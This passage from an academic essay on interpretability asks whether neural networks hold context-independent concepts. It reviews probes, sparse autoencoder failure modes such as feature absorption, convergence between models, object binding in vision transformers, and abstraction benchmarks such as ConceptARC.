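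The patching between formats comes close to such a test for function-vector heads. On corrupted English prompts, patching the strongest head with averages from French prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by 41 percentage points, and using averages from multiple-choice prompts raised it by 23 points. In the other direction, averages from open-ended English prompts raised it by only 2 points on multiple-choice prompts. A multiple-choice answer also requires matching a word to its letter, which may explain part of the difference. As a predictor of the model's behaviour, a variable for the relation located in these heads therefore generalises well between languages but poorly from open-ended questions to multiple choice.

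## Whether the concepts are in the network or in the method used to read it

A flexible enough translation can make any network seem to implement any algorithm, and the tools for finding concepts have a milder version of this problem. A probe learns from labels a researcher chose. If the label "cow" applies on every background, training pushes the probe towards a readout that ignores the background, regardless of how the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder gets no labels, but its training penalises active entries, which favours some dictionaries over others that describe the network equally well. An apparently context-free concept could therefore come from the method. A method can also make a separable representation look entangled.

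### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe could do without using grammatical information from the network. They trained probes to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, using the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the grammatical tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

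| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one can also learn nearly any arbitrary list of tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

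A probe for *animal* could score well by memorising *dog*, *cow* and *horse* separately, without generalising from these instances to the type. The control task measures how easily it could do this. To find out whether it did, one can train the probe on some animals and test it on others, which is a form of cross-condition generalisation.

Later work criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the control task simpler than the real one and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. It reads a property by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on the model's vectors,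 and this method still reached 74.48% on random tags. A vector that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up the word's tag, so what the vector supplies and what the probe supplies cannot be sharply separated.

Abdelwahab and colleagues' scrambled-label check on their ambition probe is weaker than a control task, because they tested the probe on the true labels. Any probe trained on random labels would fail that test, even one powerful enough to memorise the whole training set, so the result doesn't rule out that the probe learned the concept rather than finding it in the network. Their other check is more informative. They compressed the vectors before training so that the probe had fewer weights. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe with 40 weights was still 78% accurate, compared with 91% for one with the full 4,096.

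Researchers can also avoid the problem by not training a classifier. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) computes each direction as the difference between two averages on one set of examples, then applies it unchanged to another set. Such a direction has no spare capacity for memorising, and the paper compares it with random directions as well as random labels. But the researcher still chooses which examples go into each average.

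Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is *readable*, not that the network uses it.

### Fixing a concept's boundary before measuring it

If the researcher's labels define the concept, it helps to state the definition first and to use examples that differ only in that concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues call this *delineation*. They defined each concept and took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both following the template's sentence structure. In one pair for ambition, the speaker in the first text aims to reach a million followers this year, and the speaker in the second needs the followers to see something. The researchers then used a second prompt to relabel every text according to the definition, having refined the prompt until its labels matched at least 90% of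 several hundred human labels. They kept only the pairs with opposite labels, which left 11,854 texts for ambition.

Pairing removes sentence structure as a clue but leaves vocabulary, so a probe could succeed on averaged word vectors alone. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on 50 stories per concept, each 32 sentences long. The concept appeared only in the two sentences that linked the story's three paragraphs. On average, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell again afterwards. When the researchers gave a probe the average of all the vectors up to each word, the pattern disappeared. They take this as evidence that the model does more than collect words. But that average includes every earlier sentence, which would dilute any signal, so averaging only the words of the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

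Delineation makes the boundary explicit and lets other researchers apply it to other models, but it can't show that a model's own boundary is in the same place. The same language model wrote the training and test examples, so the probe may have learned how that model writes about ambition. Students labelled the samples used for checking, and some of those samples were quite subjective.

### How a sparsity penalty leaves holes in a concept

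Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the problem of chosen labels, but their sparsity penalty causes a different one. Suppose a network represents every animal with a direction *a* and adds a perpendicular direction *g* for dogs. If we ignore differences among the other animals, a cow is *a* and a dog is *a* + *g*. Of 1,000 inputs, 250 show animals, and 50 of those show dogs. Two different dictionaries, each with two entries of length 1, can reconstruct all the inputs perfectly.

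| | Separate entries | "Animal" absorbed into "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The two entries | *a* and *g* | *a* and (*a* + *g*)/√2 |
| Code for a cow | 1 × first | 1 × first |
| Code for a dog | 1 × first + 1 × second | 1.41 × second |
| Active entries, all inputs | 300 | 250 |
| Sum of activations, all inputs | 300 | 271 |
| Animals that activate the first entry | 250 of 250 | 200 of 250 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active entries or sums their activations, so training favours it. Its first entry responds to cows, horses and cats, so a researcher who looked at examples would name it "animal", but it never responds to dogs. The network in this example has no such gap, because *a* is fully present in the vector for every dog.

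Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. They trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature appeared only with a more common one, in the same proportions as the dogs and animals above, the entry for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present.

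They then looked for absorption in real language models, using a property with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an entry responded to most words that start with S but not to "short". Instead, "short" activated another entry, which responded to variants of that word. This second entry pointed only slightly in the direction that a probe had found for "starts with S", but it was active about five times as strongly as the main entry, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Removing it greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When the researchers first subtracted the probe's direction from the entry, removing what was left had no significant effect. So in this case the probe had found something general that the model uses, and the dictionary had split it across entries.

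Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates the problem because it counts only clear cases and doesn't work in the later layers. First letters are convenient to test but aren't typical concepts. The argument still applies wherever one concept implies another, as *Jersey* implies *cow* and *cow* implies *animal*. It also gives a specific reason to doubt that an entry such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to every mention of the bridge.

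*Feature splitting* is less misleading. Several narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace one broad entry in a small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found one entry for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. Together the two entries still cover the concept, and a researcher who finds both can combine them.

### Many dictionaries for one network

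The penalty can also create entries that combine unrelated properties. Suppose a network represents three animals and three surfaces completely separately. A dictionary with one entry for each animal and one for each surface has six entries and needs two active entries per picture. A dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "cow on sand" and "horse on grass", needs only one, so the penalty can favor it. This larger dictionary would make the network look entangled, even though the network uses the same direction for every cow.

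In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries contain such combinations. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to rebuild each direction from a small number of more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein divided into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a direction's parts picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. They also came from a sparse autoencoder, so they may not be basic either.

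Small dictionaries avoid some of these combinations but leave out some features. Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. In a dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction. The team concludes that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

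In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers from which training starts, keeping the dictionary size, the network, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired up entries from different dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its entries were similar both in what activated them and in the direction they added, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for each. Two dictionaries with 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

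One entry with no counterpart in the other dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The unshared entries were therefore not all noise, and some may describe something in the network that another training run divided up differently. Consistency also depends on the method. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of activations were more consistent than those that allow a fixed number of active entries, and smaller dictionaries were more consistent than larger ones.

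*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. It reports that the stable entries carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones have little effect and respond mainly to rare surface forms. As a group, the unstable entries also span much the same subspace in each run. The network seems to determine this subspace, while the random start determines which directions are used to describe it. A claim about abstraction may therefore hold for a subspace even when it fails for an individual entry in it.

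### Tests with random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights, which had learned no concepts. A language model described each autoencoder entry from examples, and the description was scored by how well the model could use it to judge which words in other texts activated the entry. In the largest model, scores were about as high for the randomised copies as for the trained network. They fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

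The last result suggests an explanation. In a randomised network, the word "cow" still enters as the same vector each time, and an entry that responds to that one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, while entries for the randomised ones mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Training thus added something closer to abstraction than to interpretability, which the standard scores did not detect. But a wide spread alone isn't evidence of abstraction, because the spread was also wide when each word's vector was pure noise.

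In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activation vectors made from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Each type explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. They then took Gemma 2 2B, whose true features are unknown, left the network intact, and compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of whether changing dictionary entries can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

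Directions that stay "close to random" can still learn more than the phrase suggests. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so each unit-length direction could still gain a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to its start. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so training can turn that component towards the feature and raise the cosine between them to about 0.6. Fixing the random directions completely is therefore a cleaner test. Dictionaries built this way scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary dictionaries. Training the directions does matter, but a dictionary can get much of the usual scores without it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

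### Proposed repairs

Several recent designs try to remove these faults. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual penalty, which treats each input separately and so doesn't reward an autoencoder for using the same "animal" entry for a cow and a dog. It adds a term that favours consistent choices across a batch of inputs, and reports much less of both faults with no loss in reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) has the autoencoder learn features in a hierarchy, so a general concept can keep its own entry above the more specific ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the autoencoder's weights and checks the result by comparing autoencoders trained from different random starts, as Paulo and Belrose did.

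These repairs work by adding preferences to the method, which makes their successes harder to interpret. A hierarchy found by an autoencoder designed to find hierarchies is weaker evidence that the network contains one. Agreement between random starts is also limited evidence, because a method that ignored the network and always returned the same dictionary would agree perfectly across starts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries can function similarly without containing the same features. A repaired dictionary would be more convincing if it predicted the effects of interventions on inputs not used to train it, and clearly beat a random dictionary on the same test.

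### Whether independent networks arrive at the same concepts

The main reply to all these doubts is that if networks with different designs and random starts converge on the same concepts, the method used to read them is less likely to have created those concepts. Agreement between networks is different from agreement between dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries differed even for the same network.

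John Wentworth gave a reason to expect convergence in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the world itself favours certain summaries, so that many different learners will find them. To predict how a gas will affect things far away, for instance, one needs its temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. In later work with David Lorell, he made the idea more precise. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of a scene, such as an animal's head and its hindquarters. A summary *Λ* is natural if it meets two conditions:

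- once *Λ* is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂;
- either part alone is enough to work out *Λ*.

If two learners have summaries *Λ* and *Λ*′ that both meet these conditions, the summaries must contain the same information. *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine *Λ*′ on their own. But once *Λ* is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and two independent variables can't both determine a third unless it is already fixed. So *Λ* determines *Λ*′, and by the same argument *Λ*′ determines *Λ*.

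This result is strong, but it guarantees only that learners will agree on a summary, not that the summary will separate a concept from its context. Suppose *X*₁ is the animal, *X*₂ is the ground, and cows always stand on grass and horses always on sand. The summary "cow on grass or horse on sand" then meets both conditions, and every learner would agree on it. The result also concerns what a summary contains, so it doesn't imply that a network will encode the summary as a single direction. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems available at the time did not establish the hypothesis's main claims, and that the hypothesis had little experimental support.

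The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of that name, is easier to test. It holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers gave pictures to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models. This comparison needs neither labels nor a dictionary, so the objections to probes and sparse autoencoders don't apply to it.

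The highest overlap between the two kinds of model was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours among about a thousand items, chance would give 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity to measure. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that some measures can also understate similarity, because each network packs its features into its neurons in a different way.

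Agreement about neighbours is also compatible with all three views of context. If the nearest neighbours of a picture of a cow on grass and of its caption are other cows on grass, the overlap is high whether the models keep the cow separable from the grass or mix the two. Two networks with identical entangled codes, like the one in the toy table, would get a perfect score.

Networks trained separately could agree because their training data is similar. Web photographs of cows mostly show them on grass, and captions mention the two together, so independent networks can learn the same association. Hu and colleagues found that a change of context shifts the representations of words in ways that are partly predictable from one language model to another, so models share some of their dependence on context. Networks may also agree because their designers gave them similar starting points, the nearest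 equivalent to the innate feature space in Laurence and Margolis's account. So although convergence is good evidence that a concept is not an artifact of the probe or dictionary used to find it, it is weak evidence that the concept is free of context.

A better test would train networks on data with different correlations. One network could be trained on cows in pastures and horses on beaches, and another on the reverse. After aligning the two networks' spaces using other objects, one could check whether a cow-minus-horse direction from either network also separates cows from horses in the other. If it did, a shared association with grass could not be the reason, because the backgrounds were opposite. The Waterbirds networks come close to this test because they were trained with different shares of usual backgrounds, but they all started from the same ImageNet pretraining.

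## Whether a context-independent representation is a concept of an object

General features for colours and shapes may not tell a network which colour belongs to which shape, as CLIP's errors on pairs of coloured shapes suggested. If a network represents a scene by adding up one direction for each feature in it, a red square next to a blue circle gives

*red* + *square* + *blue* + *circle*

If a network represents a scene by adding together a direction for each property, a blue square next to a red circle gives the same vector as a red square next to a blue circle, even if each direction has an abstraction score of 1. Working out which properties belong to the same object is called the *binding problem*.

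The *square* feature also can't show that there are two squares. If the network takes the maximum over positions, two squares give the same value as one. If it adds the values, two squares give twice the value of one, but a single square might give the same total by activating the feature twice as strongly. Representing two squares as two objects, even when they look identical, is called *individuation*.

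Features for combinations, such as *red square*, would distinguish the two scenes. But ten colours and ten shapes would require 100 such features, and adding ten sizes would raise the number to 1,000. If these features had unrelated directions, the representation of a red square would have nothing in common with that of a blue square, and the network would lose its general representation of squares. Keeping the general features requires some other way to mark which of them belong to the same object.

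### Object binding in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each, so the patches on a red square can be coded as red and the patches on a blue circle as blue. Since most objects cover many patches, the network still needs to know which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained networks represent this. Their probe takes the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches and estimates the probability that both lie on one object. Slightly simplified, it is

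*p* = σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

On DINOv2-Large, a network trained without labels, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%, the share of pairs that come from different objects. The probe reached 84.2% on a network trained with ImageNet labels and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. All four are vision transformers, so the probe's accuracy seems to depend more on how a network is trained than on its architecture.

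A linear probe did much worse, but it could not have succeeded however the network stored the information. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If car patches score *u* and boat patches score *v*, and both 2*u* and 2*v* are high enough to count as "same object", then *u* + *v* is too, so the probe wrongly classifies a car patch and a boat patch as the same object. Its poor performance therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the network stores the information in a form that requires multiplying the two vectors.

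A probe could also do well by recognising classes, since a car patch and a boat patch can't belong to one object. The researchers tested this with a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped similar surfaces. In the middle layers it increasingly separated individual cars, and in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. This is only one picture, but it suggests that the layers with the most general representation of cars may be the worst for distinguishing one car from another.

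In another test, with four identical cars, the researchers subtracted the vectors of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on the other three. The differences formed three clearly separate clusters, one for each of the three cars. The researchers take this as evidence of a compact code for object identity, but the cars also differed in position, and a code for position alone could produce the same clusters.

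To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled these parts among the patches. They then retrained a layer that outlines objects. The average overlap between predicted and true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network's error on its original training task rose. Replacing each patch's part with the average for its object raised the overlap to 37.0%, though this required giving the network the true outlines. The shuffling result suggests that later processing depends on something in these parts. But shuffling may also have destroyed other information about the patches, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on tasks.

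Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal is mostly local. The probability that the probe joins two patches of the same object falls with the distance *d* between them, roughly as

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

For DINOv3, a later network of the same family, *λ* was about 5.5 patches on one set of photographs, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The decay appeared with three kinds of probe. Singal grants that some decay is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

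The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance. Simply comparing the patches' similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Hiding part of an object made no difference after accounting for object size. The signal is therefore useful for following a surface, but it would be unreliable for counting objects of the same class, such as cows in a herd.

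### Giving each object its own vector

Object-centric learning builds the separation into the model. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) describes Slot Attention as the field's mainstream approach. In this method, vectors called slots compete for the parts of a picture. In each round, according to *FORLA* (2025), the model computes how strongly each slot attends to each part and updates the slot with a weighted sum of the parts. The model is usually trained to rebuild the picture from the slots, which encourages it to divide the scene into objects.

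If this works, the red square and the blue circle occupy different slots, and exchanging their colours changes what the slots contain. Two identical squares can also occupy two slots. The order of the slots has no meaning, so the model doesn't need a rule about which square comes first.

Natural photographs are harder to divide into objects than simple drawings, so researchers now train the model to reconstruct features from a large pretrained network instead of pixels. In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) combined slots from several layers of a vision transformer, whereas earlier methods used only the last. They report the best results so far in finding objects without labels, which fits the finding that information about individual objects peaks before the last layer. In *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, Zhao and Kannala (2025) reduce redundancy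 among slots, which matters for counting because one cow spread over two slots could be counted as two.

Slots address binding and individuation directly, but they don't guarantee general concepts. A slot might outline a cow perfectly and still represent it differently on grass and on sand.

### Lopes's argument about half-entities

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that convolutional networks can't have concepts without a further system. He applies Husserl's objection to empiricist abstraction. A red triangle is similar to a red square in color and to a green triangle in shape. On Lopes's account, a network can specify each of these respects only through similarity to earlier cases. Those cases were also similar in some respect, which the network must specify in the same way, and so on without end. He also argues that explaining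 identity of content by similarity of content is circular, because similarity presupposes identity.

Lopes concludes that such networks represent only what Quine called "half-entities". These correspond to mass nouns such as "water", which refer to stuff rather than countable things. A system limited to half-entities could register that there is more cow around, but not that this is a second cow or the same one as yesterday. That would require what Quine called the apparatus of identity and quantification, which includes plurals, negation, pronouns and words such as "same" and "every". Lopes proposes adding a *language of thought*, an inner code of symbols that Fodor defended. The network would learn a cow-like pattern from examples, and a close enough match would activate the symbol COW, which could then be used in logical reasoning.

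A network with a direction for red needs no further comparison to find the respect in which two red things are alike, because its fixed weights determine how far each picture's vector lies along that direction. The network computes this from the pixels in a limited number of layers, so the regress doesn't describe how it computes. Lopes could reply that his regress concerns what makes the direction represent *red*, but similarity to earlier inputs is only one possible answer to that question. Geiger and colleagues, for example, appeal to the information a state carries, how the network uses it, and whether it can be wrong.

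Lopes also infers from the AlexNet paper that the network's content consists of similarities, because the network's designers compared pictures by the distance between their vectors. But they did this to inspect the network, and AlexNet doesn't need those distances to label a picture. Pooling can also produce identical values, not just similar ones. In the example of the shifted edge, the maximum was exactly 0.9 for both pictures.

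His argument also depends on Buckner's claim that max-pooling performs Locke's subtraction. That claim is doubtful because the deepest layers still contain information about position and size. The argument would need a separate premise to cover transformers.

The point about individuation doesn't depend on the regress, and I think it is the stronger part of the paper. Lopes borrows Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's example of a network that recognises pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter. The network may reliably group similar pictures without representing Jeter as an individual human being. The results on vision transformers partly support this worry, because the signal for individual objects weakens with distance and partly follows class. But they also show that networks can acquire some information about individual objects without a language of thought.

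In his original paper, Buckner says that he is not trying to explain concepts in Frege's sense, which require agreement between different thinkers and objective standards of correctness. He claims only that networks have "subjective category representations", and he allows that general intelligence may need other components. He could therefore accept that convolutional networks lack the apparatus of identity and quantification without giving up his account of abstraction, but the account would then show at most that networks have one ingredient of a concept.

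Another requirement is that the system can use the representation in the right kinds of computation. Shea (2023) argues that human concepts take part in two kinds and connect them. One kind depends on what the concept is about, such as inferring *gives milk* from *cow*, while the other works for any A and B, such as inferring "this is B" from "every A is B" and "this is an A". A network that only labels pictures of cows could have a fully context-independent representation of *cow* and never use it in the second kind of computation.

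### Fodor's criteria as unit tests

Fodor set out five conditions for concepts. Concepts must be mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, and be able to combine into other concepts. Many must be learned, and different people must be able to share them. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned parts of these conditions into four tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They left out learning because hardly anyone disputes that networks learn.

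One study used artificial pictures in 18 classes with nonsense names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of smooth ovals. The researchers tested an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, two versions of CLIP, and two networks trained from scratch. They used linear classifiers to predict the class and detect its component concepts. To remove a concept, they deleted the direction that best separated its values.

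| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Labels follow the visible properties that define the class | Passed, at about 98% |
| Token of type | A detector trained on some classes finds the same component in unseen classes | Mostly passed, at about 75% with the least varied training and better with more |
| Modular | Removing one component leaves the others readable | Largely passed, less reliably with the least varied training |
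| Causal | Removing a component stops the network from using it to label pictures | Failed by all five networks |

The token-of-type test is a form of cross-condition generalisation, so success on it is evidence that a network represents each component independently of its context. The grounding result was weaker when colour was a misleading clue. After the pretrained networks were trained with each class in its own colour 99% of the time, they were about 75% accurate on pictures without that correlation, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

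The failure on the causal test is harder to interpret. After deletion, the detector could no longer find the component, but the class labels still reflected it far more often than chance. The labels must have depended on information elsewhere in the vector, as in the toy network whose answers did not depend on its invariant number. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "oval and horizontal" as a separate symbol, alongside its two components. The deletion method may also explain the failure, because it removed only one direction. When they deleted more directions, performance on all the concepts got worse.

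They also looked for the causal link across layers. The networks generally recognised components before whole classes, and the overall error rates were about what you would expect if the classes depended on the components. But on individual pictures, the component detectors and the class predictor mostly made different mistakes until the last layer.

Passing all four tests would not show that a network has solved the binding problem. The classes are simple conjunctions, so the order of their components doesn't matter. A network that coded a dax as *oval* + *horizontal* + *smooth* could pass every test and still be unable to distinguish a red square with a blue circle from a blue square with a red circle. Lovering and Pavlick note that their tests are necessary but not sufficient for Fodor's conditions, and that they don't cover structures in which order matters.

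### Relations between shapes

Relations are a useful test of object concepts because they can stay the same when every visible feature changes. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on three relations in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, which they submitted in 2022, before the recent multimodal models.

To learn *same* and *different*, the networks trained on 20,000 pictures of two irregular shapes that varied in position and size. With limited retraining, accuracy reached 82.2%, but it fell nearly to chance on new shapes. For enclosure, the networks had to judge whether a dot lay inside a closed figure. They reached 74% when every layer could change and about 66% on new kinds of figures, but follow-up tests indicated that they weren't using enclosure. In the last task, the networks learned to judge which of two polygons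 had more sides when the polygons had three to five, but they did no better than chance with six to ten. People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and easily applied them to new pictures.

Baker and colleagues connect these failures to the local nature of convolution. In their earlier work, networks that had learned to distinguish squares from circles labelled a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curves. These results are evidence that two older networks lack concepts of relations, but they don't show that neural networks in general can't have them.

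### Correct answers and intended abstractions

Current models do very well on some puzzles designed to test abstraction. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had verified a score of 92.5% by July 2026. The score is strong evidence that a model can find rules that work in unfamiliar puzzles, but it doesn't show which concepts those rules contain, because different rules can fit the same examples and even give the same answer on the new grid.

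Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models to state their rules. They used ConceptARC, an easier set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as *inside and outside*. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number representing their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was about which colours occurred least often.

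When the models received the grids as numbers, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, at medium reasoning effort and without programming tools. People solved 73.0% from pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended abstractions considerably less often than people's. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell to about 4 to 6%, although a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended abstractions. Accuracy therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts when the grids were numbers and underestimated it when they were pictures.

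A stated rule may not be the one the model used. Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the stated rules reasonable evidence of the rules the models used, but the check can't distinguish two rules that produce the same grid. The models also date from 2025, so the proportions may be different for models that now do well on ARC-AGI-2.

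A model that has found the intended rule should also be able to reuse it. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models can apply an inferred rule across closely related tasks, using the nearly solved ARC-AGI-1. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

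A model that solves 63.5% of grids on average would solve all ten grids for 63.5% of the puzzles if it either had the right rule for a puzzle or got every grid wrong. If it instead had a 63.5% chance on each grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰). The result lies between these two figures. Models seem to have a dependable rule for some puzzles, while for many others their rule is wrong in some cases or they apply it unreliably.

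The hardest concepts included *count*, where the best model scored 33.3%, *order* (40.3%) and *same and different* (44.1%). The best score for *centre* was 83.3%. Counting and comparing require a model to distinguish several objects, so this pattern is consistent with models having difficulty individuating objects.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the puzzles involved different rules and concepts. They did not cluster mainly by concepts such as *inside and outside*. This is evidence for general representations of operations, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of *inside*. The operation may account for most of the similarity between vectors, as the question format did for function vectors. One could test this by training a probe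 to detect *inside* on puzzles that require recolouring and applying it to puzzles that require removal.
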